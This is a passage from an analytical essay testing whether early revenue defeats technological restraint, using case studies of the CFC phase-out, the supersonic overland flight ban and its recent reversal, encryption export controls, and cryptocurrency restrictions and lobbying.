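Some of the main uses of CFCs ended sooner than others. Differences in the available substitutes can explain this, but differences in time to revenue cannot, because all the main uses were earning money before anyone restricted them.

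| Use | What replaced CFCs | When CFCs largely went out of use in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | Butane, propane, pumps and roll-ons, all available by 1975 | 1975–1978 |
| Cleaning circuit boards | Water-based cleaners, or processes that need no cleaning | Early 1990s |
| New refrigerators and car air conditioners | Mainly HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine | By 1995 |
| Asthma inhalers | New propellants, which needed medical approval | 2008 for the commonest type |

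Governments did not restrict uses of CFCs that had no substitute, and inhalers are an especially clear example. The treaty let countries keep making CFCs for inhalers because patients could not safely go without them and regulators had to approve each reformulated drug.

Existing equipment also prolonged CFC production. In 1993 the Clinton administration persuaded DuPont to keep producing CFCs through 1995, a year longer than it had planned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs*. The EPA expected 90 million cars with CFC air conditioners to be on the road after production ended, and one garage was already charging more than $100 for a refill that had recently cost $40. Because the government was protecting drivers who depended on CFCs, and DuPont was ready to stop making them, the extension looks more like a result of lock-in than of revenue.

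The higher price hardly mattered to buyers of new equipment. The National Academies put the price of CFCs at $2,250 a tonne, so half a kilogram of refrigerant cost a little over $1. A refrigerant ten times as expensive would add about $10 to the price of a refrigerator that sold for several hundred dollars. Each of the many users lost little, so they had no strong reason to resist once their suppliers had switched to supporting restrictions.

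Good substitutes were not ready in 1987, though. DuPont had promising candidates for refrigeration but no commercial production, and the industry thought it needed about five years. The treaty's first version required only a 50% cut, which countries could achieve largely by giving up CFC aerosols and wasting less. The full phase-out followed when the replacements were close to market. Restraint also led to some of the alternatives. Electronics firms were used to cleaning circuit boards with CFC-113, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Once they knew it would disappear, many found they could do without that kind of solvent, and DuPont lost sales it had expected its own substitute to win.

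Substitutes alone were not enough to bring about restrictions on CFCs. In 1986 DuPont relied on much the same chemistry it had abandoned around 1980, and nobody had acted on it in between. The obvious change between those dates was the discovery of the ozone hole. Without that discovery, the United States might still have tightened its rules eventually, since CFC production was growing again, but probably several years later.

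The small size of the business also helped. A company can give up 2% of its sales without risking its future, particularly when the margins are thin. This case doesn't show whether DuPont would have behaved as well if Freon had been half of its revenue. The hope of selling replacements explains DuPont's support in 1986 but not the aerosol ban, from which it expected only losses.

CFCs are therefore clear evidence against the idea that early revenue is enough to defeat restraint. They do not refute the narrower claim by Mechanize's founders, because substitutes could soon do everything CFCs did at a price people barely noticed. They also show that revenue can delay restraint without preventing it. Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the treaty, and another eight before American production largely ended.

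### Cheating, exemptions and the ozone layer since

The phase-out has mostly held. Every country has ratified the treaty, and by the Ozone Secretariat's count, its members have eliminated 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2010, but in 2018 atmospheric scientists found that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found foam manufacturers there using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal factories. By 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to about their earlier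 level, and global emissions had dropped by around 18,000 tonnes in a year.

The foam makers behaved as the revenue claim predicts. They had immediate customers, saved a little on every batch, and thought nobody would catch them. But their extra emissions were less than 5% of the global total at its peak in the late 1980s. When a substitute costs slightly more, large companies may comply while smaller ones still have a reason to cheat, so the treaty needs monitoring even where it has succeeded.

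Monitoring remains patchy. In November 2026 the treaty's members could not agree on arrangements for new measuring stations in regions that have few, mostly in the global South. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade. Atmospheric levels of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls, imply larger emissions than countries report.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected a return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, 2025). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, but NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and estimates that it would have been 1–2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

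The treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that firms use as raw materials for other products, such as carbon tetrachloride, may now matter more than the illegal factories did. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape and that production would decline (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Instead, use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and about 3.6% now escapes, according to Down To Earth's report on the study, *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years.

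## Supersonic airliners: weak profits and a ban that lasted half a century

Restrictions on CFCs took a profitable product off the market, but whether anyone gave up a profit on supersonic airliners is less clear. The United States stopped funding its own supersonic airliner in 1971 and banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only their national airlines bought it. Noise restrictions may have blocked a valuable technology, or the aircraft may have been a bad business that would have failed anyway.

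### Booms over Oklahoma City

President Kennedy announced the American programme in June 1963, a day after the airline Pan Am took options on Concorde. Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966 with the 2707, which was meant to fly at 2.7 times the speed of sound. The government paid at least three quarters of the development cost, because no manufacturer would take on most of the risk.

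Noise was a problem from the start. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves along its length, which merge on the way down into one from the nose and one from the tail. People on the ground hear a crack like thunder. This boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, and is heard across a strip roughly a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. An airliner flying from New York to Los Angeles at 50,000 feet would expose about 120,000 square miles to the boom.

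In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested whether people would tolerate regular sonic booms. Military aircraft produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). About eight occurred on a typical day, and none at night. Interviewers questioned nearly 3,000 residents three times. In the first round, about 90% thought they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely, but by the last round only 73% did. Residents filed thousands of damage claims, mostly for broken glass and cracked plaster.

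Acceptance of the noise had fallen as people heard more of it, even in a city with many aviation jobs. Supporters of the airliner could point out that a large majority still accepted it, but if a quarter of the people under every supersonic route had objected, airlines would have had millions of opponents.

### Why Congress stopped paying

William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. Mancur Olson's theory does not easily explain volunteer groups like this one. Boeing, its unions and the Nixon administration were on the other side.

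Opponents also attacked the cost. Kennedy had promised that the government would spend no more than $750 million, but by the end of the program it had spent about $1 billion without completing a prototype. Officials expected royalties to repay the government by roughly the 300th sale, but airlines had reserved delivery positions for only 122 aircraft. Economists as far apart politically as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson opposed the subsidy.

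The ozone argument came late in the funding debate. In March 1971 the atmospheric physicist James McDonald told Congress that water vapour from a supersonic fleet could thin the ozone layer and cause about 10,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States. Harold Johnston's better-known paper, which warned about nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, appeared that August. The Senate had already voted 51 to 46 to end the funding, so the paper can't have influenced the decision.

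Congress had withdrawn only a subsidy. Boeing could legally have continued with its own or its investors' money, but it did not. The prospect of regulation had also weakened the business case. In April 1970, the FAA had proposed a ban on supersonic flight over land, so anyone considering an investment in 1971 had to assume that the aircraft would be confined to ocean routes.

### The 1973 rule

The FAA adopted the ban in March 1973, forbidding civil aircraft to exceed Mach 1 over the United States without special permission. The agency's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the purpose was to keep sonic booms from reaching people, not to restrict speed for its own sake. The FAA chose a speed limit because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too limited to enforce one.

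People on the coast still heard booms from aircraft out at sea, so in 1978 the FAA also prohibited supersonic airliners bound for American airports from causing booms that reached the country. The same rule set noise limits for take-off and landing but exempted Concordes that had flown before 1980, because making them comply would not have been practicable or economically reasonable. The rule therefore treated existing aircraft more leniently than future ones, as the revenue claim would predict. But the exemption did not cover sonic booms, the main source of public anger.

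### What Concorde earned

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, in a treaty with no provision for withdrawal. They expected development to cost £150–170 million, but it had cost about £1.1 billion by the time passenger service began in 1976. British ministers wanted to cancel the project in 1964 but feared what France could claim under the treaty. National prestige and the treaty kept the work going despite a poor commercial case.

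Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes. Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973, two months before the American ban became final but almost three years after the FAA had proposed it. Other airlines followed. The price of oil then rose sharply, which hurt Concorde especially because it used several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet.

Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, seven with British Airways and seven with Air France. The first routes ran from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro via Dakar. Flights to Washington began in 1976, and flights to New York followed in 1977 after a legal fight over airport noise. New York became the main route, and most of the others closed within a few years. The American airline Braniff operated Concordes between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, but it had to keep them below the speed of sound, and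 it lost money.

British Airways eventually made an operating profit on Concorde, though Air France did worse. British Airways reportedly took in £1.75 billion from the aircraft over 27 years and spent about £1 billion running it, an average profit of £28 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, 27 years of that income had a present value of about £260 million in 1976, less than a quarter of the development cost. Even this estimate is too high, because it ignores inflation and the cost of building the aircraft.

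The same figures allow a rough estimate of the sales Concorde needed. Each British Airways aircraft produced a surplus worth about £37 million in 1976. Subtracting the price of an aircraft at the time, roughly £23 million, leaves £14 million to pay for development. Recovering £1.1 billion would have taken about 80 aircraft, slightly more than the airlines' combined options. Each would also have had to produce as large a surplus as British Airways' seven, which flew mainly between London and New York, probably the best supersonic route in the world.

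Without an American land market, Concorde could cover its running costs on one or two routes but came nowhere near repaying its development costs. Access to that market would have helped, but it probably would not have been enough. The Soviet Union's Tupolev Tu-144 flew passengers over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in a country where residents could not organise against the noise. It made 55 passenger flights in 1977 and 1978 before the airline withdrew it. The Tu-144 was unreliable, so it is weak evidence about what a better aircraft could have earned.

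### How a ban can postpone revenue

The land ban made supersonic travel less profitable by removing routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Suppose, using invented figures, that a manufacturer spends $3 billion on development and could then earn $200 million a year from ocean routes and another $400 million from land routes. It discounts future income at 15%, and for simplicity development takes no time.

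| What the manufacturer expects | Ocean routes, present value | Land routes, present value | Total | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | $1.33 billion | $2.67 billion | $4 billion | Yes |
| A ban that ends in 20 years | $1.33 billion | $0.16 billion | $1.5 billion | No |
| A permanent ban | $1.33 billion | None | $1.33 billion | No |

The manufacturer will not build until it expects the ban to end within about three and a half years. Until then it sells nothing, even for the ocean routes where its aircraft would be legal, so the ban itself delays revenue. Someone who looked at this industry after 30 years would find no revenue and a ban that had held, and might wrongly conclude that the ban held because revenue was far off.

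Blake Scholl, the founder of Boom Supersonic, which is developing an airliner called Overture, told Fortune (2021) that the private-jet market "won't be viable" until supersonic aircraft can fly over land. He pointed to Aerion, which had been developing a supersonic business jet and had just closed for lack of finance. Scholl had an obvious interest in blaming the ban on overland supersonic flight, but his reasoning is plausible for business jets, whose owners fly largely within the United States.

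The ban explains less about large airliners, because they were planned for ocean routes. NASA spent more than $1 billion in the 1990s on research for a 300-seat supersonic aircraft that would have crossed oceans, and stopped in 1999 after Boeing lost interest. Boom also based its case for Overture on ocean routes. One Mile at Time's *Boom CEO Makes Business Case For Supersonic Travel (It’s A Stretch)* mocks the company's estimate of a market for more than 1,000 aircraft, because it assumes that Overture would capture all business-class demand on flights over water of more than two and a half hours. If Overture captured a tenth of that demand, the same calculation would give a market for about 100 aircraft.

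The ban probably delayed supersonic business jets, and it weakened an already poor commercial case for supersonic airliners. In 1970, before the ban, airlines could reasonably expect some revenue within a decade, but a manufacturer could not count on a profit. This suggests that restraint held partly because there was little profit to give up, even though customers were already waiting.

### The reversal since 2025

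On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with a noise standard. The FAA announced its proposal on 30 June 2026, almost seven months late. It would let aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if the boom raised air pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. The booms over Oklahoma City mostly measured between one and two pounds per square foot, so the proposed limit is roughly a tenth of that or less.

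The FAA expects operators to meet the limit at first by a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air, and air is usually warmer near the ground than at cruising altitude, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends. If the aircraft flies slowly enough, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. In a standard atmosphere without wind, sound travels at about 295 metres a second at cruising altitude and 340 at sea level, so the aircraft can fly at up to about Mach 1.15 (340/295) without an audible boom.

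An ordinary airliner cruises at about Mach 0.85, so the technique would cut cruise time by about a quarter. Overture's full speed of Mach 1.7 would halve it. The proposal therefore opens the land routes, but with only about half the time saving. Operators would also have to adjust their speed to the weather along each route, and the FAA has no estimate of the cost.

NASA is working on a different solution, the experimental X-59, whose shape keeps the shock waves from merging so that people should hear a soft thump. It had made 15 test flights by early June 2026, none faster than Mach 0.95, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). NASA planned to fly it faster than sound that month. The results could eventually support a looser standard, but for now the FAA would still prohibit any thump above 0.11 pounds per square foot.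 The International Civil Aviation Organization does not expect to finish its standard for quieter booms until 2031.

By late 2026 the FAA had not issued a final rule, so the 1973 ban was still in force. Public comments closed on 17 August, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens (2026), and the agency hopes to finish by mid-2027. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to lift the ban. Airlines would also need a separate rule on take-off and landing noise before putting a new supersonic airliner into service. The FAA does not expect anyone to apply to certify an aircraft based on the current proposal alone.

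Boom's small demonstrator, the XB-1, has flown faster than sound, and on 10 February 2025 it used Mach cutoff to keep its sonic boom from reaching the ground. The company had 130 orders and pre-orders for Overture by March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), though none from British Airways or Air France. United Airlines agreed in 2021 to buy 15, with options on 35 more. Concorde's history shows that such agreements may not lead to sales, since its only two buyers were the national airlines of the countries that built it.

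Overture is also late. In 2021 Boom planned to roll out the first aircraft in 2025 and fly it in 2026. It later moved those dates to 2027 and 2028 but kept its target of carrying passengers in 2029. In October 2026 Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, said in an interview that this was "not going to happen in '29", according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

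Meanwhile, Boom has turned to making gas turbines for AI data centres. In November it ran a prototype of the engine core that the turbines will share with Overture (Kardoudi, 2026, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*). Turbine sales could pay for the aircraft, or the aircraft could become a sideline. Boom has put the product it can sell sooner ahead of the airliner it was founded to build, just as the restriction on that airliner is about to loosen. This supports the idea that early revenue attracts investment, but it is little evidence that early revenue makes restraint fail.

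### Why the rule is changing now

Expected revenue does not explain the timing well. United ordered its supersonic jets four years before the executive order, and the FAA still says it cannot estimate the industry's revenue and profits. It counts only two manufacturers actively developing supersonic passenger aircraft. The only saving it could estimate was about $2.4 million in paperwork costs over five years, shared between the industry and the agency.

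As Olson thought, a small industry can still influence a technical rule that few people follow. In August 2025 the FAA held eight meetings about the change with six manufacturers and two trade associations. No comparable group spoke for people on the ground, most of whom had never heard a civil sonic boom because the ban had worked. But the president had already ordered the repeal, so the meetings can have affected only its details.

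Mach cutoff made the reversal easier to defend, because without it the FAA would have had to permit loud booms or leave the ban largely in place. But NASA had demonstrated the technique and published the results by 2016, so Boom's flight four months before Trump signed the order gave supporters of repeal a timely example of something engineers already knew was possible. The X-59 had not yet flown when he signed.

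A change in politics fits the dates best. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead on supersonic policy, and the agency simplified applications for test flights and then worked on an international standard. By mid-2026 it had issued only four special permits for supersonic flight, the first in 2003. The executive order set a deadline for repealing the ban and presented supersonic flight as a contest for national leadership, much as Kennedy had in 1963.

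The proposed rule would let airlines fly faster than sound over land but would still protect the people below from loud booms, as Oklahoma City's residents wanted. Overture's makers would have good reason to ask for a higher limit once the aircraft was in service, because flying at full speed over land would save passengers about twice as much time. The FAA's response to that request would test the revenue claim better than the repeal itself.

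## Encryption and cryptocurrency: restrictions on technologies with early revenue

Supersonic airliners had interested customers but little prospect of profit. Cryptography and cryptocurrencies had both. Cryptography is the science of encrypting messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Cryptocurrencies, such as bitcoin, are digital money that people can exchange without a bank. For decades "crypto" was short for cryptography, but today it usually means cryptocurrencies.

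Encryption was a small business for about two decades before online shopping made it essential. By contrast, people were trading Bitcoin for dollars within two years of its launch in 2009.

### Secrecy orders and export licences

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method called public-key cryptography. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it. Strangers can communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret code. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes this as a challenge to the US government's long monopoly on ciphers. Encryption already had some paying customers, because IBM had developed a cipher for a British bank's cash machines. Other businesses had begun to see the potential of networked computers, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories.

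The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so it had reason to worry about encryption research. In 1977 one of its employees warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting this research at a conference could break export law. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers to make sure the universities would back the presenters legally. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) notes that NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and that a Senate committee thought the employee had acted alone.

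In April 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one for an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and one for the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for radios. Several companies had shown interest in the Phasorphone, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. Officials withdrew both orders within months, after the inventors publicised them. The order on Davida's device lasted about as long as the order on the Phasorphone, so expected revenue does not seem to explain why the restrictions failed. The NSA then settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send it their papers for comment.

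Export licences were much more effective. American law treated encryption as a munition, so firms needed permission to sell it abroad. From 1992 officials readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1998 a campaign group built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key, which would have taken about three seconds to find at the same rate.

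Jarvis and Martin explain in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the law did not restrict sales within the United States, but many manufacturers sold the weaker version everywhere because they didn't want to make two. For about two decades, the export controls therefore restrained a product that was already earning money. Revenue probably helped the controls hold, because a software company with foreign customers could lose business if it broke the rules, while a professor who published had no such business to lose.

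### The Clipper chip and online commerce

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while federal agencies kept a copy of each chip's key. Police could obtain the key with a court order. The government hoped people would accept this system, known as key escrow, in place of encryption it could not read, but the chip found few buyers. Replacing CFCs had made little difference to people buying refrigerators, whereas key escrow would allow the US government to listen to a foreign company's calls.

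Demand for encryption was growing quickly because people would not type their card numbers into a website that thieves could read. Amazon's annual sales rose from about $500,000 in 1995 to $1.6 billion in 1999. Most of this money went to companies whose products depended on encryption, not to those that sold it. Microsoft, which was not mainly an encryption company, dominated the lobbying against the controls, largely through trade associations. Bill Gates and Jim Bidzos, the head of the encryption company RSA Data Security, met for a full day to discuss how to overturn the controls.

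The industry argued that the controls sent business abroad without keeping encryption from anyone. In 1993 a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones.

The government gave way in stages:

- In late 1996 it let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a revised form of escrow in which private firms could hold the keys.
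- In 1998 it relaxed the rules for 56-bit products generally and allowed stronger encryption for some customers, including insurance companies and foreign subsidiaries of American firms.
- In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review. The final rules followed in January 2000.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that officials expanded parts of the 1999 plan after companies and privacy groups criticised it. According to the same agency's *Encryption Technology* (2001), the final rules seem to have satisfied industry but not the privacy groups, which still worried about surveillance. This suggests officials cared more about the companies' objections.

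Congress passed none of the bills introduced to loosen or tighten the controls. In 1999, five House committees produced partly contradictory versions of one of these bills. The administration revised the export rules itself, which did not require a vote in Congress.

### Whether lobbying ended the controls

Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 officials, campaigners, industry representatives and others involved in the dispute. Most thought the industry's fear of losing foreign sales was the main reason key escrow ended. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Stewart Baker, who had been NSA's chief lawyer, recalled that nobody closely examined the industry's claim about foreign sales. He thought foreign customers might have accepted escrow if their own governments had held the keys, but said "[n]obody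 relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

The 11 participants, out of 55 people the researchers approached, were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier. The study also explains why the government abandoned key escrow around 1997, which is a slightly different question from why it freed encryption exports in 2000.

In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program. A judge in Washington dismissed a similar case the same year. McConnell said that policy papers never mentioned these cases as relevant to key escrow. But in May 1999, four months before the administration announced its new policy, an appeals court upheld Bernstein's victory. The prospect of losing in court probably made officials more willing to concede. According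 to EPIC's *Previous Crypto Policy News*, another appeals court ruled in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but this came too late to influence the new rules. The rulings also do little to explain why companies became free to export finished products, because they concerned source code.

Software is easy to copy, so the controls were hard to enforce. Philip Zimmermann's Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program released in 1991, soon spread around the world. Customs officers opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without giving a reason. Nobody needed a commercial motive to evade the controls, since PGP was free. But PGP was so hard to use that McConnell described it as "background noise" in policy discussions. Baker thought NSA would gladly have let hobbyists write encryption programs if every company with sales above $10 million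 had agreed not to. The agency worried mainly about commercial products, which could give strong encryption to people who knew nothing about it.

Foreign supply was part of the commercial argument, because the controls would have cost American firms fewer sales if other countries had imposed them too. A presidential advisory committee reported in 1998 that the controls had helped encryption companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. Key escrow also needed other countries' cooperation, but in 1997 the European Commission rejected it and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it.

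Government opposition had also weakened. NSA supported looser export controls in the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), though the FBI remained opposed. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, was the only interviewee who thought industry had little influence. He gave more weight to the court rulings and public anger about privacy.

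Industry pressure still looks like the main cause, though the courts and foreign competition strengthened industry's case. This supports the revenue claim only if the claim is about how much money is at stake. A forecast based on the date of the first sale would have put the controls' failure in the 1970s. They failed later, after much larger businesses had come to depend on encryption, so lock-in and revenue fit the timing equally well.

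### China's bans on cryptocurrency

Bitcoin miners run computers that maintain the currency's shared record of payments. The computers compete to add the next batch of transactions by guessing solutions to a mathematical puzzle, and the winning miner receives new bitcoins. A miner can start earning as soon as the computer is running, without finding a customer.

China restricted cryptocurrency in three main steps. In December 2013 it barred banks and payment companies from handling bitcoin. In September 2017 it prohibited companies from raising money by selling new digital coins and ordered its exchanges to stop trading. In May 2021 it announced a crackdown on mining, which provinces carried out over the following weeks, and that September it declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal. Officials cited financial risk. Cryptocurrency also gave people a way around China's limits on moving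 money abroad.

China had a lot of mining revenue to give up. Miners worldwide were receiving about 900 new bitcoins a day. At $35,000 each, roughly the price in June 2021, China's 46% share would have been worth about $5 billion a year before costs.

Researchers at Cambridge estimate where mining takes place from the internet addresses of some of the miners. Their figures give each country's share of the computing power devoted to bitcoin:

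| Country | April 2021 | July–August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | None recorded | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* reports that China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling well before the crackdown, so the ban did not cause all of the decline. The share had been 75.5% in September 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Bitcoin Mining Dominance Was Slipping Before the Crackdown Started*.

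The recorded fall to zero was probably misleading too. Miners can hide their location by connecting through a computer in another country. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that Chinese miners seem to have done this until they thought it was safe to stop. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* attributes the recovery to covert operations.

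China's ban more than halved the country's share of the world's bitcoin mining in nine months. But a fifth of the world's mining remained there, so restraint did not hold in the sense of making mining rare. Much of the business moved abroad, and Rauchs's *Geographic shift* shows that the United States had taken first place by August 2021. The total computing power used for mining soon reached a new record. The ban failed to reduce bitcoin mining worldwide, though if China mainly wanted to protect its own financial system, it achieved part of its aim.

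### How regulators stopped Libra

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that its more than two billion users would be able to send one another by phone. Libra was a *stablecoin*, a cryptocurrency whose issuer holds reserves to keep its value steady. Facebook had 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. Its 2018 revenue was about $56 billion, so it could easily afford the project. It planned to launch Libra in 2020 and expected to be able to start earning from it within a year or so.

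Governments feared that a private currency on the scale of Facebook's proposed Libra would weaken central banks and help money launderers. Many legislators also distrusted Facebook because of its record on privacy. Within two weeks of the project's announcement in June 2019, senior House Democrats had asked the company for a moratorium. In September the French finance minister said that France could not allow Libra to develop in Europe.

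Regulators did not need to outlaw Libra because it depended on firms they already supervised. In October 2019 Senators Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown warned Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe that if they took part, they could expect closer scrutiny of all their payment activities. All three left within days, and PayPal had already left. Libra might have earned these companies money in the future, but remaining in the project put their existing revenue at risk. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, then promised Congress that Facebook would not launch Libra anywhere until American regulators approved.

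Libra's managers spent two more years trying to satisfy regulators. They replaced the original design, a single coin backed by several currencies, with a plan centred on coins tied to one currency each, and renamed the project Diem. In 2021 they withdrew their application for a Swiss licence and arranged for Silvergate, a Californian bank, to issue a dollar coin. The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silvergate, never approved the project. In January 2022 Diem sold its technology to Silvergate for about $180 million. Its chief executive said that conversations with federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead.

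Other companies issued stablecoins without waiting for approval. Tether, the largest stablecoin, had launched years earlier without the kind of consent Facebook was seeking. Regulators stopped Facebook's product, but issuing stablecoins became more common, and the total in circulation grew from a few billion dollars in mid-2019 to more than $100 billion by the time Diem closed. Facebook's size made it easier to stop, because governments feared it and the company had a huge existing business to protect.

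### From lawsuits to the stablecoin law

The United States restrained cryptocurrency mainly through lawsuits by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and never banned it. The SEC argued that many coins were securities and that companies were illegally selling or trading them without registering. It sued the payments company Ripple in 2020 and the exchanges Binance and Coinbase in 2023. The collapse of another exchange, FTX, in November 2022 had made the industry even less popular in Washington.

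Some Democrats began siding with the industry before Donald Trump returned to office. In 2024 the Senate voted to overturn SEC guidance that made it costly for banks to hold customers' crypto, with support from 11 members of the Democratic caucus, including its leader, Chuck Schumer. Diehl's *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption* reports that President Biden vetoed the measure. In 2025 the SEC dropped its cases against Coinbase and Binance. LPE Project's *The Results of the Crypto Bro Elections*, a critical account, says the agency has largely given up on regulating crypto.

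In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which allows companies to issue dollar stablecoins if they back them with safe, short-term assets. The law legitimised the business but also regulated it. Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Move Fast and Break Everything* that banks might have opposed the law more strongly if it had not appeared to prohibit issuers from paying interest.

The industry has had less success with the Clarity Act, which would set rules for digital assets more broadly. The House passed it in July 2025 with the votes of 78 Democrats, and in May 2026 Republicans moved it through the Senate Banking Committee, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). On 15 September it received 49 votes in the Senate, where it needed 60. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it, as CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about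 crypto bill* (2026) reports. The bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, according to Daodu (2026), in *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*

### What the industry's election money bought

Crypto companies spent $134 million on the 2024 elections, according to Noosphere's *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* (2026). Most of the money went through Fairshake, a political group whose main backers include Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In Ohio, Fairshake helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a prominent critic of crypto who had warned Libra's partners.

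Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him. Estimates of the industry's total spending in 2026 range from more than $170 million (Grigera Naón 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*) to roughly $200 million (Lang and Price 2026, *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*). Fairshake told an industry newsletter that about 92% of its candidates had won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White is a critic of the industry, but separating the races this way is reasonable because money spent on near-certain winners is weak evidence of whether spending works.

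Even victories in close races are hard to attribute to crypto money. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which Adam Schiff won. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* reports that the pro-Israel group AIPAC also gave $5 million to a group backing Schiff. Schiff was later one of 16 Senate Democrats who helped the GENIUS Act pass a test vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto builds 2026 war chest to protect foothold in Congress*.

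The best statistical evidence comes from Ferguson and colleagues, who analysed the votes of 212 House Democrats. They added up the crypto money given to each legislator or spent on their behalf, subtracted money spent against them, and controlled for ideology and for the income and Hispanic population of their districts. Each additional $1,000 was associated with 0.2% higher odds of voting for the GENIUS Act (p = 0.008). For the Clarity Act, the estimate was half as large and less certain (p = 0.051).

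The effect of each $1,000 compounds, so an extra $100,000 would multiply the odds by about 1.22. For a Democrat with this group's average 48% chance of voting for the GENIUS Act, that would raise the chance to about 53%. More than half received under $10,000, which would change the chance by at most about half a percentage point.

These figures could exaggerate the effect of money, because donors prefer legislators who already agree with them. They could also understate it, because the study would count a vote as unrelated to spending if a legislator received no crypto money but voted for a bill to avoid being Fairshake's next target. White thinks much of the industry's power comes from this kind of fear.

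Democratic votes did not decide the result in the House, where the GENIUS Act passed by 308 to 122 with 102 Democrats in favour and needed only about ten of them. In the Senate, the bill needed Democrats to reach 60 votes, but the number of senators voting was too small for a similar analysis to be reliable. The money may well have mattered there, but nobody has shown that it changed the outcome. Trump's conversion from sceptic to supporter better explains the end of the SEC's lawsuits, since he chose the agency's new leadership. Crypto companies had backed his campaign, and his family has made a great deal of money from the industry, so revenue may have influenced that decision more directly than it did Congress.

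### Evasion, repeal and a product that never launched

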